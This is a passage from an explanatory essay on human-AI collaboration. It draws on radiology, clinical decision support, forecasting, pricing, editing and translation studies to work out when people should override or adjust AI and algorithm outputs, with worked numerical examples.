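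Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, and hurt when the probability was in the middle range. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, and hurt those who would have been confident that the finding was absent.

### Two mistakes with the AI's probabilities

A reviewer who used the predictions correctly would not have become less accurate. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues studied the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without AI.

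Their model uses odds. By Bayes' theorem, a radiologist should multiply their own odds by the strength of the AI's evidence. These radiologists behaved as if they first raised the AI's evidence to the power of 0.26 and their own odds to the power of 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, or odds of one to four, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. If the two sources are independent, the chance should rise to 69%, but with the radiologists' exponents it rises only to 34%.

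Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, which means giving the AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own judgement. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds evidence of it.

Automation neglect wastes good advice, but it can't by itself explain why the advice did harm. The harm came from radiologists also treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This double counting, described earlier, can even push an estimate in the wrong direction.

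Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, the radiologist puts the chance at 50% after looking at the X-ray, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI has read the same signs, the best estimate is probably below 50%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate, to about 59% with the weights above. Similarly, in the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average, while correct updating would have lowered them.

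Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how this mistake should affect them. Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Effect of treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
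| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost zero, which is why the AI made no difference on average. The researchers had not preregistered this model, but it was the only one of those they compared in detail that reproduced the harm from middling predictions.

### Giving each X-ray to the AI or the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each case if a hospital assigned cases based on the AI's predicted probability. The options were the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and tried different values for the harm of a missed finding.

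If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. This division would reduce the total harm from errors and save about $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read every case.

Few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, because either the AI or the radiologist usually does better alone. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but the AI alone is more accurate. When the AI is unsure, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them less accurate. A hospital might therefore do better to hide uncertain predictions than to show them and rely on radiologists to override them.

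The result depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. If they made none, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. The result also comes from a calculation on stored X-rays, one finding at a time, with an old classifier that showed only probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether it applies to generative AI.

### Which radiologists gain

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, but a hospital couldn't use the obvious characteristics to identify them in advance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would gain. Radiologists who were less accurate without the AI didn't reliably gain more either.

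When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unaided skill and their improvement with AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more. When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant. Using the same cases is misleading because some radiologists score badly without AI through bad luck, and they tend to improve the next time whatever help they get. Any hospital that compares its doctors before and after it introduces an AI could mistake this kind of improvement for a benefit of the AI.

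The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more than the radiologist's background. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the prediction was within 20 points of the panel's probability, but rose by about 17 points when it was more than 80 points off, which was rare. Radiologists evidently had trouble recognising even some very bad predictions.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists and found that accuracy without AI and calibration, considered together, predicted how much a radiologist gained from AI. Calibration was measured as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate gained more, and among equally accurate ones, the better calibrated did.

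These differences are small. A typical difference in accuracy (one standard deviation) went with a difference of 0.7 percentage points in improvement, and a typical difference in calibration went with 0.5 points. The calibration result was also no longer statistically significant in several of Martin's checks, including one that used another common measure of calibration. In a smaller study from 2023, *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced radiologists gained most, but overall accuracy rose only from 75.4% to 78.3%, which could be due to chance. Until someone finds better predictors, a hospital would have to follow Yu and colleagues' advice and test each radiologist with the AI on cases like the hospital's own.

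### When researchers plant wrong advice

Real AI errors are often too rare to show how many a doctor would catch, so some researchers plant errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 stored mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

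In the table, the third column is the catch rate measured directly. The last column applies the earlier break-even formula.

| Experience | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Loss | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points | 28% |

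Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones, but they still missed more than half. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, a radiologist who followed every suggestion would be right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would be right 71% of the time and inexperienced ones 62%.

Even the experts disagreed with about 18% of the right suggestions. Some of these overrides may have done little harm, since neighbouring categories on the scale can be hard to tell apart. If so, the break-even rates in the table are too high. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, and doesn't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

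*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 stored brain scans, both with and without AI. The AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Each group had very few readers, but the effect was smaller among more experienced readers, as in the mammography results.

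Training may matter more than age or job title. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 210 German doctors and nurses whether photographs showed maceration, skin softened by moisture at the edge of a wound. The participants judged six photographs alone and six with AI advice. Half of the advice was wrong, and nobody had told the participants that it could be wrong.

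| Group | Agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|
| No certificate in wound care | 45.8% |
| Certificate in wound care | 29.1% |
| Nurses | 39.4% |
| Doctors | 37.5% |
| Aged 39 or under | 37.6% |
| Aged 40 or over | 39.9% |

In these figures, "not sure" counts as half an agreement. Clinicians who had done better on the first six photographs accepted wrong advice less often, while those who thought the system more useful accepted it more often.

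*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) covers 223 doctors and nurses who made 1,338 decisions in the same kind of task. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with correct advice as with wrong advice. At those odds, a clinician who is right 50% of the time with wrong advice would be right 91% of the time with correct advice. Longer work experience was associated with 1.89 times the odds of a correct decision, which would raise 50% to only 65%. Introducing the AI had no clear effect overall, because the gains from correct advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly offset each other. The two papers come from the same team and may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

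A systematically biased AI can lower clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than an ordinary AI raises it. Physician's Weekly summarises an experiment in which clinicians made 73.0% of diagnoses correctly without AI. An ordinary AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3. Explaining the biased predictions to clinicians recovered only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

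These experiments measured how well doctors resist the AI's errors, while Yu and colleagues measured overall gain and found that experience did not predict it. Both results can hold, because an experienced doctor who catches more of the AI's errors may also learn less from its right answers and end up with the same overall gain as a beginner. The balance also depends on how often the AI errs, since resisting bad advice helps much more when the AI is wrong on 30% of cases than when it is wrong on 2%.

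Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong answer to an easy case, whereas an AI tends to fail on difficult cases that the doctor may also get wrong. The catch rates from these experiments are therefore only a rough guide to how many AI errors the same doctors would catch in their own work.

### Doctors with language models

A language model can discuss a whole case with a doctor. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% among those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

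That gap doesn't measure overrides, because doctors chose what to ask GPT-4, while the researchers wrote the prompts when they tested GPT-4 alone. A doctor who asked a poor question may never have seen the answer that GPT-4 gave the researchers. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, every doctor with AI got the model's opinion on the whole case, and these doctors scored well above those without AI. So the way doctors use a model can matter a great deal, although the two trials also differed in other ways.

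The kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues measures overrides better because doctors saw GPT-5's suggestions directly and the trial tested doctors alone, doctors with GPT-5, and GPT-5 alone. Doctors did better with GPT-5 than without it, but GPT-5 alone did best, so on balance doctors lost about 196 right answers per 1,000 by departing from its suggestions. They could list three diagnoses, so they could have added one from GPT-5 without giving up their own first choice, but they often didn't.

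Those doctors almost never abandoned a right answer for a wrong one from GPT-5. However, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. The results may differ because the doctors in the kidney trial committed to an answer before they saw the model's.

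The evidence on language models comes from written cases, in which the model and the doctor get the same organized facts. The doctor therefore lacks most of the private information that comes from examining a patient, so these trials provide little evidence about overrides based on it. The kidney trial suggests that when a doctor has only the written case, overriding a strong model usually makes the diagnosis worse. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. Unless doctors have also become better at judging when to override a model, their overrides would probably reject even more correct diagnoses now.

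### AI flags on real scans

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed real patients as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The records cover more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it reported one.

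Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. The rates alone can't show whether their judgement improved or they checked less carefully. Suppose 15 of every 100 positive findings are false. Radiologists who reject 30 must be wrong about at least 15 of them. Those who reject 12 could be right about all 12 and miss only 3 false findings, or wrong about all 12 and miss all 15.

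Scan volume rose by 16% and the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, while the speed of diagnosis stayed about the same and deaths did not change. This is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether individual overrides were right, because most patients would survive many kinds of error.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none. Unless their patients differed greatly, they can't all have been using the AI well.

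Clinicians also miss errors in older automated readings. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught about 75% of the errors, a much higher share than in the mammography experiment. The errors they missed put patients at risk, and 10% of all the cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

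### Why doctors override so many alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs, dangerous combinations and unsuitable doses. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, so they are much simpler than the AI systems above. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

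Many of these overrides are sound. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. Reviewers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged about 53% appropriate, with rates ranging from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts. A doctor who overrides an allergy alert may have information the system lacks, such as that the patient has already taken the drug safely.

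High override rates result partly from low *precision*, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags nine of them along with 91 safe ones. Its precision is 9%, and a doctor who made no mistakes would override 91 of the 100 alerts. Obeying every alert without checking would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous prescription were more than about ten times as harmful as changing a safe one.

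Low precision can justify a high override rate, but it doesn't justify overriding alerts unread. If checking an alert takes two minutes, a doctor who checks 100 alerts spends 200 minutes to find nine dangerous prescriptions, or about 22 minutes for each. That is a good use of time if the danger is a serious bleed, but not if it is a mild stomach upset. But a doctor who sees ten false alerts for every real one will probably start to skim them all.

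Software that issues fewer alerts can prevent more harm, even if it detects fewer dangerous prescriptions, when doctors check a larger share of its alerts. Suppose a stricter version flags only seven of the dangerous prescriptions and 14 safe ones. Doctors who properly check all 21 alerts catch seven dangerous prescriptions, while doctors who check half of the first version's alerts catch four or five.

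*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. A hospital that pressed doctors to override fewer alerts could therefore make care worse, especially for the kinds of alert they usually have good reason to override. It would do better to review a sample of overrides for each kind of alert, then remove or narrow the alerts that doctors rightly override and find out why they override the others. Nanji and colleagues' figures suggest that allergy alerts could be narrowed and that overrides of kidney alerts need investigation.

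## How far to change a forecast, a price or a draft

A doctor usually has to accept or reject a diagnosis, but someone reviewing a sales forecast can raise it by 2% or by 50%. Prices and drafts also allow changes of any size. The reviewer therefore has to decide how much to change, and a change in the right direction can still do harm if it is too large.

### The best weight on two estimates

Suppose an AI forecasts sales of 1,000 units and a reviewer, before seeing that figure, expects 1,100. The reviewer could choose any figure in between, and the best one depends on how large the AI's and the reviewer's errors usually are and how strongly those errors are correlated.

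Let *a* and *h* now stand for the typical errors (standard deviations) of the AI and the human, and ρ (rho) for the correlation between their errors. Assume that neither is too high or too low on average. If the final figure gives the human estimate a weight *w* and the AI's the remaining 1 − *w*, the variance of its error is

*w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*ah*

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

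*w* = (*a*² − ρ*ah*) ÷ (*a*² + *h*² − 2ρ*ah*)

Say the AI is typically 10 units out and the reviewer 20:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the reviewer | Typical error at that weight | Typical error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 0.7 | −18% | 9.6 | 14.0 |

If the AI's and the reviewer's errors are independent, the reviewer should move the forecast a fifth of the way towards their own, from 1,000 to 1,020, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they should leave it unchanged. At that correlation, when the AI is 10 units too high, this reviewer is also 10 units too high on average, so the gap between the two estimates doesn't help predict the AI's error. In general, the weight on the reviewer's forecast falls to zero when ρ equals *a* ÷ *h*.

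Above that point, the weight on the reviewer's figure turns negative. At a correlation of 0.7, the reviewer is 14 units too high on average when the AI is 10 too high, so the best figure lies slightly beyond the AI's, on the side away from the reviewer's. Few organisations know the correlation well enough to act on this, so a weight of zero is safer.

In every row of the table, splitting the difference between the reviewer's figure and the AI's is less accurate than using the AI's alone. Even when their errors are independent, a plain average is more accurate than the AI only if the reviewer's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the AI's.

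An organisation can estimate the weight without measuring *a*, *h* or ρ separately, by using its records to compare the changes reviewers wanted with the changes that would have made the AI's figures right. If the AI's figures needed to rise by 20 units on average when reviewers wanted to raise them by 100, the weight is 20%. Different kinds of case need different weights, because a reviewer who knows about a coming promotion may be far more accurate that month than usual.

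### What planners did to 66,000 forecasts

The best records of this kind of modification come from companies. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 sales forecasts from four companies, along with the software's original predictions and what customers then bought. Three of the companies were manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) and the fourth was a retailer. Planners at the manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts, often in meetings with sales and marketing staff. The retailer's planners had far more products to cover and changed about one forecast in ten.

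The table divides the changes by direction. A change was in the right direction if it moved the software's forecast towards actual sales, even if it overshot them. "Smaller" and "larger" changes are those below and above the median size, measured as a percentage of the original forecast. Errors are shown before and after the planners' changes, as percentages of actual sales.

| | Right direction, smaller changes | Right direction, larger changes | Mean error | Median error |
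|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Downward changes helped on every measure. Upward changes by the manufacturers lowered the median error but raised the mean, because a minority were very bad. Fildes and colleagues blame optimism, which would also explain why planners who cut a forecast tended to cut it too little.

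The mean somewhat exaggerates the contrast between upward and downward changes. A forecast that is too low can't be more than 100% out, but one that is too high has no such limit. If a firm forecasts 150 units and sells 50, the error is 200%. Upward changes can therefore produce larger percentage errors.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the manufacturers' changes cut the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. A ban on upward changes would have raised this gain to about 9 points, averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed. The paper puts it at more than 20, but that is the average gain on only the forecasts that planners lowered. Nine points is still a large improvement, though a ban would also have blocked the many upward changes that were right.

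The retailer's results look worse than they were. Its planners often raised a forecast to the amount of stock they wanted to hold so that the shop would seldom run out. If they expected to sell 500 units but entered 550, the extra 50 counted as a forecasting error. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the practice because colleagues could mistake the higher figure for expected sales, and because nobody had worked out how much spare stock was worthwhile.

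### Why small changes achieve so little

A change can reduce an error by at most the size of the change, and a change in the wrong direction increases the error by exactly that amount. Suppose a planner raises forecasts by 5% and is right about the direction 55% of the time, as the manufacturers were with their smaller upward changes. The average gain is at most 0.5% of the forecast (55% of 5 minus 45% of 5). If the planner raises forecasts by 40% and is right 74% of the time, the average gain could be as much as 19%.

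Large changes can also overshoot, but the margin for error is wide. If the software forecasts 100 and sales turn out to be 120, any revised forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement. A change in the right direction makes the forecast worse only if it is more than twice as large as it should have been.

Fildes and Goodwin think that planners made large changes mainly when they had strong evidence, because a big mistake would attract their managers' attention. Small changes were often hedges against unreliable information, or tweaks that showed the planner was doing something. A consultant told them that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts they discussed early, and accepted the later ones once they had made enough changes to justify the meeting. At the drug company, such meetings took about 80 hours of staff time a month.

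An obvious remedy is a minimum size for changes. Fildes and colleagues tested one by cancelling the smaller half of the changes in the most recent fifth or so of each company's data. They compared this with two other remedies: halving every change, and applying weights that they had estimated from the earlier data. The figures are mean percentage errors:

| | Software alone | Planners' forecast | Smaller changes cancelled | Every change halved | Estimated weights |
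|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 38.1 | 32.9 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6 | 29.8 | 36.0 | 49.3 | 28.6 |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 27.4 |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2 | 23.6 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 18.9 |

Cancelling the smaller changes did not reduce the mean error, except by a trivial amount in one row, and it made downward revisions clearly worse. It did better on median error for upward changes, especially at the retailer, where the median fell from 41.8% to 35.6%. Halving every change improved forecasts where planners had been too optimistic, but made them worse where planners had been too timid. The estimated weights did best overall, because they could shrink upward changes a lot while leaving the manufacturers' downward changes almost intact.

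The main reason for a minimum is therefore to save time, and it would make more sense to set it in money than as a percentage. On a product that sells 10,000 units a month, the 5% change that gains at most half a percent removes at most 50 units of error. If each unit of error costs 20p, the change is worth at most £10, which may not cover the cost of discussing it. On a product that sells 500 units a month, the same change is worth at most 50p.

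The software at these companies was poor. It used simple methods that extrapolate from past sales, and at the retailer it did worse than assuming sales would stay the same as in the last period. Planners have less to correct in a better system. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, have since analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. As before, large downward changes tended to help and upward ones were more likely to do harm. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, which is the usual reason for letting them change its forecasts.

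### Overriding a stocking tool or changing its inputs

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But merchants did better than the tool on products in their growth stage, and worse on mature and declining ones.

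The formula for weights would predict this if the tool had too little sales history to make good estimates for a growing product. Its typical error *a* would then be large, so the merchant's estimate should get more weight. For a brake pad that has sold steadily for years, the tool already has most of the useful evidence.

A newer experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which still calculated how much to stock. Profits were 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone. A merchant may well predict demand better than the software without being better at balancing the cost of storage against the cost of running out.

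The two experiments don't establish that experts should change inputs and leave outputs alone, because they may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of the tool. Restricting merchants to growing products would not be enough either. Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix shows that only 521 of the 17,476 products in the newer experiment were in that stage, so the merchants would have had no say over 97% of the range.

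### Changing a price

Online shops face the same choice with prices. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how Zalando, a large European online retailer, sets its prices. Algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the results and can override them.

A small change to a price that is already about right has little effect on profit. Suppose an item costs a shop £10, sells 100 units at £20, and loses ten sales for every pound added to the price. Profit peaks at £1,000 when the price is £20, and falls to £990 at £21 and £750 at £25. An error five times as large loses 25 times as much profit. A manager would gain 1% by correcting the price from £21 to £20, but lose 25% by mistakenly moving it from £20 to £25.

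Managers' attention is therefore most useful where an algorithm has gone badly wrong. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention algorithms that raised the price of a textbook to $23 million, and software that priced thousands of products at a penny, with losses of up to £100,000 for many small vendors. Anyone could have spotted these errors without knowing precisely what customers would pay.

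### Letting people change an algorithm slightly

So far, small changes look like a waste of effort. They may still be worth allowing if people would otherwise refuse to use the algorithm, and algorithm aversion makes that a real possibility. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict American school students' percentile ranks in a maths test. Participants could rely on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was 17.5 percentiles out on average. They earned more money for more accurate predictions.

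In the first study, which had 288 participants, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it. In the second study, which had 816 participants, 47% of those who couldn't change the predictions chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could move them by up to ten percentiles, 71% by up to five and 68% by up to two. The size of the allowance made no detectable difference, and people who could adjust the predictions used only about half of their allowance on average.

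People who could change the model's predictions made smaller errors in both studies, but mostly because they had not abandoned the model. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to methods for a first round of predictions. Those who could change the model's predictions freely did worse than those who had to accept them unchanged. Limiting changes to ten percentiles removed most of this harm, and the rest could be due to chance. Sele and Chugunova found a similar small loss when people could adjust predictions freely in much the same task.

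In the second round participants chose their own method. Average errors were 18.2 percentiles for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who used it with changes of up to ten, 20.3 for those who used it with unlimited changes and 24.5 for those who ignored it. Combining these errors with the choices in the first study gives a rough estimate of how much allowing small changes reduces error. If 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest ignore it, the average error is about 22.5. If 76% use it with small changes and the rest ignore it, the average is about 19.5. If everyone had to accept the model unchanged, the average would be 18.2, so an employer who can require this would gain no accuracy by allowing changes, though staff might be happier.

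Some of that goodwill may last. After the first round, 30% of the people who had been able to change the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way.

A tight limit would be a mistake for the companies' planners, because their large changes were the most useful. The participants in these experiments had the same nine facts as the model, so they had no good reason to change its forecasts much. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that the limit may not help when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

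### Editing an abstract that an AI wrote

Editing a draft means deciding which passages to change and how much, rather than adjusting a single number. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, studied this using the abstracts of 45 published computer science papers, and had an AI write a second abstract for each paper. People with relevant expertise then edited either the human or the AI version, and earned more if reviewers accepted the result. A randomly chosen half were told whether a human or an AI had written the draft.

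When editors weren't told the source, they changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, apparently because they found the AI's more readable. When they were told, they changed both about equally. Reviewers were no more likely to accept one kind than the other. They accepted more of the heavily edited abstracts, though this may only mean that conscientious editors did better work.

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analyzed the keystrokes from 869 of these editing sessions. They used computed measures of style to score the text before and after each burst of edits on five qualities, such as economy and coherence. Passages that started with low scores improved most. For passages that started in the top quarter, every type of edit (adding, deleting, replacing or restructuring text) lowered the scores on average.

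Regression to the mean could make edits appear to improve weak passages and harm strong ones, so one should check for it before accepting the natural advice to fix the weak passages and leave the strong ones alone.

### Could chance explain the pattern?

Regression to the mean, which made radiologists with unluckily low scores seem to gain most from AI, also affects the scores of edited drafts. Chance plays a part in which words a writer chooses, so almost any rewording is likely to raise the lowest scores and lower the highest, even if editors have no idea which passages need work.

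Da Silva and colleagues' main analysis doesn't test for this, but their results allow a rough check. Suppose editing changes neither the average score nor the spread of scores, and that scores before and after an edit have a correlation of *r*. The correlation between a passage's first score and its later improvement is then

−√((1 − *r*) ÷ 2)

In the study, the coefficients linking the first score to the improvement ranged from −0.23 to −0.39. Both quantities were measured in standard deviations, so the coefficients are roughly comparable with correlations. Edits with no average benefit would produce −0.23 if *r*, the correlation between the first and second scores, were 0.89, and −0.39 if it were 0.70. Both values of *r* would be ordinary for partly reworded text. At 0.70, a passage that starts 1.5 standard deviations below average would gain 0.45 on average, and one that starts 1.5 above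 would lose 0.45.

Regression to the mean could therefore explain the whole pattern among human editors. The scores of the finished abstracts also support this explanation, because they hardly changed. Across the five qualities scored in both kinds of abstract, the only significant changes were that the AI's abstracts became more concise but less clear about who did what.

Regression to the mean can't account for everything the study found about AI editors. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edited the abstracts, the lower-scoring half rose from the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. If this were only regression, the upper half should have fallen by about as much. Instead, its coherence fell by 14 points, its economy rose by 5, and the other three qualities didn't change significantly. So the models did improve weak abstracts on these measures, although their prompt gave them an advantage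 by listing the qualities that the researchers would score.

Editing can damage strong passages even if regression to the mean explains some of the drop in their scores. If a high score reflects an unusually good sentence, a merely competent editor who rewrites it will usually make it worse. If the score was high only because the measure is unreliable, the rewrite does no harm but wastes the editor's effort. Either way, there is little reason to polish a passage that already reads well. The data can't support the other half of the finding, that human editors are good at repairing weak passages. To test that, one group of readers could pick out the weak and strong passages and a different group could judge the edits, with neutral rewordings of the same passages for comparison.

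None of these scores measures whether a passage is true. An editor who corrects a false claim in an elegant sentence may lower the sentence's score, even when that correction is the most valuable change made to the abstract.

### Correcting a machine translation

Translators often correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, which they call *post-editing*. The two common standards are *light* post-editing, which aims for an accurate and understandable text, even if it reads awkwardly, and *full* post-editing, which aims for one as good as a human translation.

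Suppose comparing a machine-translated sentence with the original takes *c* seconds, a share *p* of sentences need repair, and each repair takes *e* seconds. If a fresh translation takes *t* seconds, post-editing is faster when

*c* + *pe* < *t*

Suppose a translator takes 30 seconds to compare a machine-translated sentence with the original, 90 to repair it and 100 to translate it afresh (all numbers here are invented). Post-editing then saves time as long as fewer than 78% of sentences need repair. Suppose also that 20% of the sentences in a draft contain errors of meaning and another 65% are correct but clumsy. Light post-editing, which repairs only the errors of meaning, takes an average of 48 seconds per sentence, so the draft is worth editing for an internal memo. A novel needs full post-editing, which repairs the clumsy sentences too and takes an average of 106.5 seconds, longer than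 translating afresh.

A translator can decide sentence by sentence whether to keep, repair or replace a draft, whereas in GDPval's calculation the expert redid the entire task whenever a draft fell short. Comparing a sentence with the original takes 30 seconds whether the translator then repairs or replaces it, so that time shouldn't affect the choice. A sentence is worth repairing only if the repair takes less than the 100 seconds needed for a new translation.

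The standard also determines which changes count as mistakes. Rewriting a clumsy but accurate sentence is part of full post-editing, but in light post-editing it wastes 90 seconds and may introduce an error. Comparing the translation with the original takes just as long under the lower standard, because a fluent translation may have dropped the word "not". As in GDPval's calculation, checking time limits the gain from even a perfect draft, here to about 3.3 times the speed of translating from scratch.

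## Choosing which cases a person reviews

To save checking time, many organisations let the AI decide some cases alone and send the rest to a person. The simplest way to choose is by the AI's confidence in its answer.

### A cut-off for the AI's confidence

C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, derived the standard rule in 1957 and developed it further in 1970. A machine that is too unsure of a character should reject it and leave it to a person. If a wrong decision costs *E*, a review costs *R* and the reviewer is always right, the AI should decide alone when its confidence is above

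1 − *R* ÷ *E*

Suppose an error costs £100 and a review £5, which puts the cut-off at 95%. The table shows what review would achieve for 1,000 invented cases, if the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI's errors | Cost of reviewing all of them | Saving from the errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 18 | £200 | £1,800 |
| 70% | 60 | 18 | £300 | £1,800 |
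| 85% | 100 | 15 | £500 | £1,500 |
| 96% | 300 | 12 | £1,500 | £1,200 |
| 99% | 500 | 5 | £2,500 | £500 |

The 200 cases below the cut-off cost £1,000 to review, and the reviewer prevents 51 errors that would have cost £5,100. Reviewing the 300 cases at 96% would cost £300 more than it saved. If the reviewer gets 3% of cases wrong, each review costs £5 plus £3 in expected errors, so the cut-off falls to 92%.

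### Separate cut-offs for positive and negative answers

If a missed tumour is much worse than a needless recall, the AI should need more certainty to clear a patient than to recall one. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes systems with two cut-offs on the AI's probability of a positive. The AI classifies cases below the lower cut-off as negative and those above the upper one as positive, and a person decides the cases in between.

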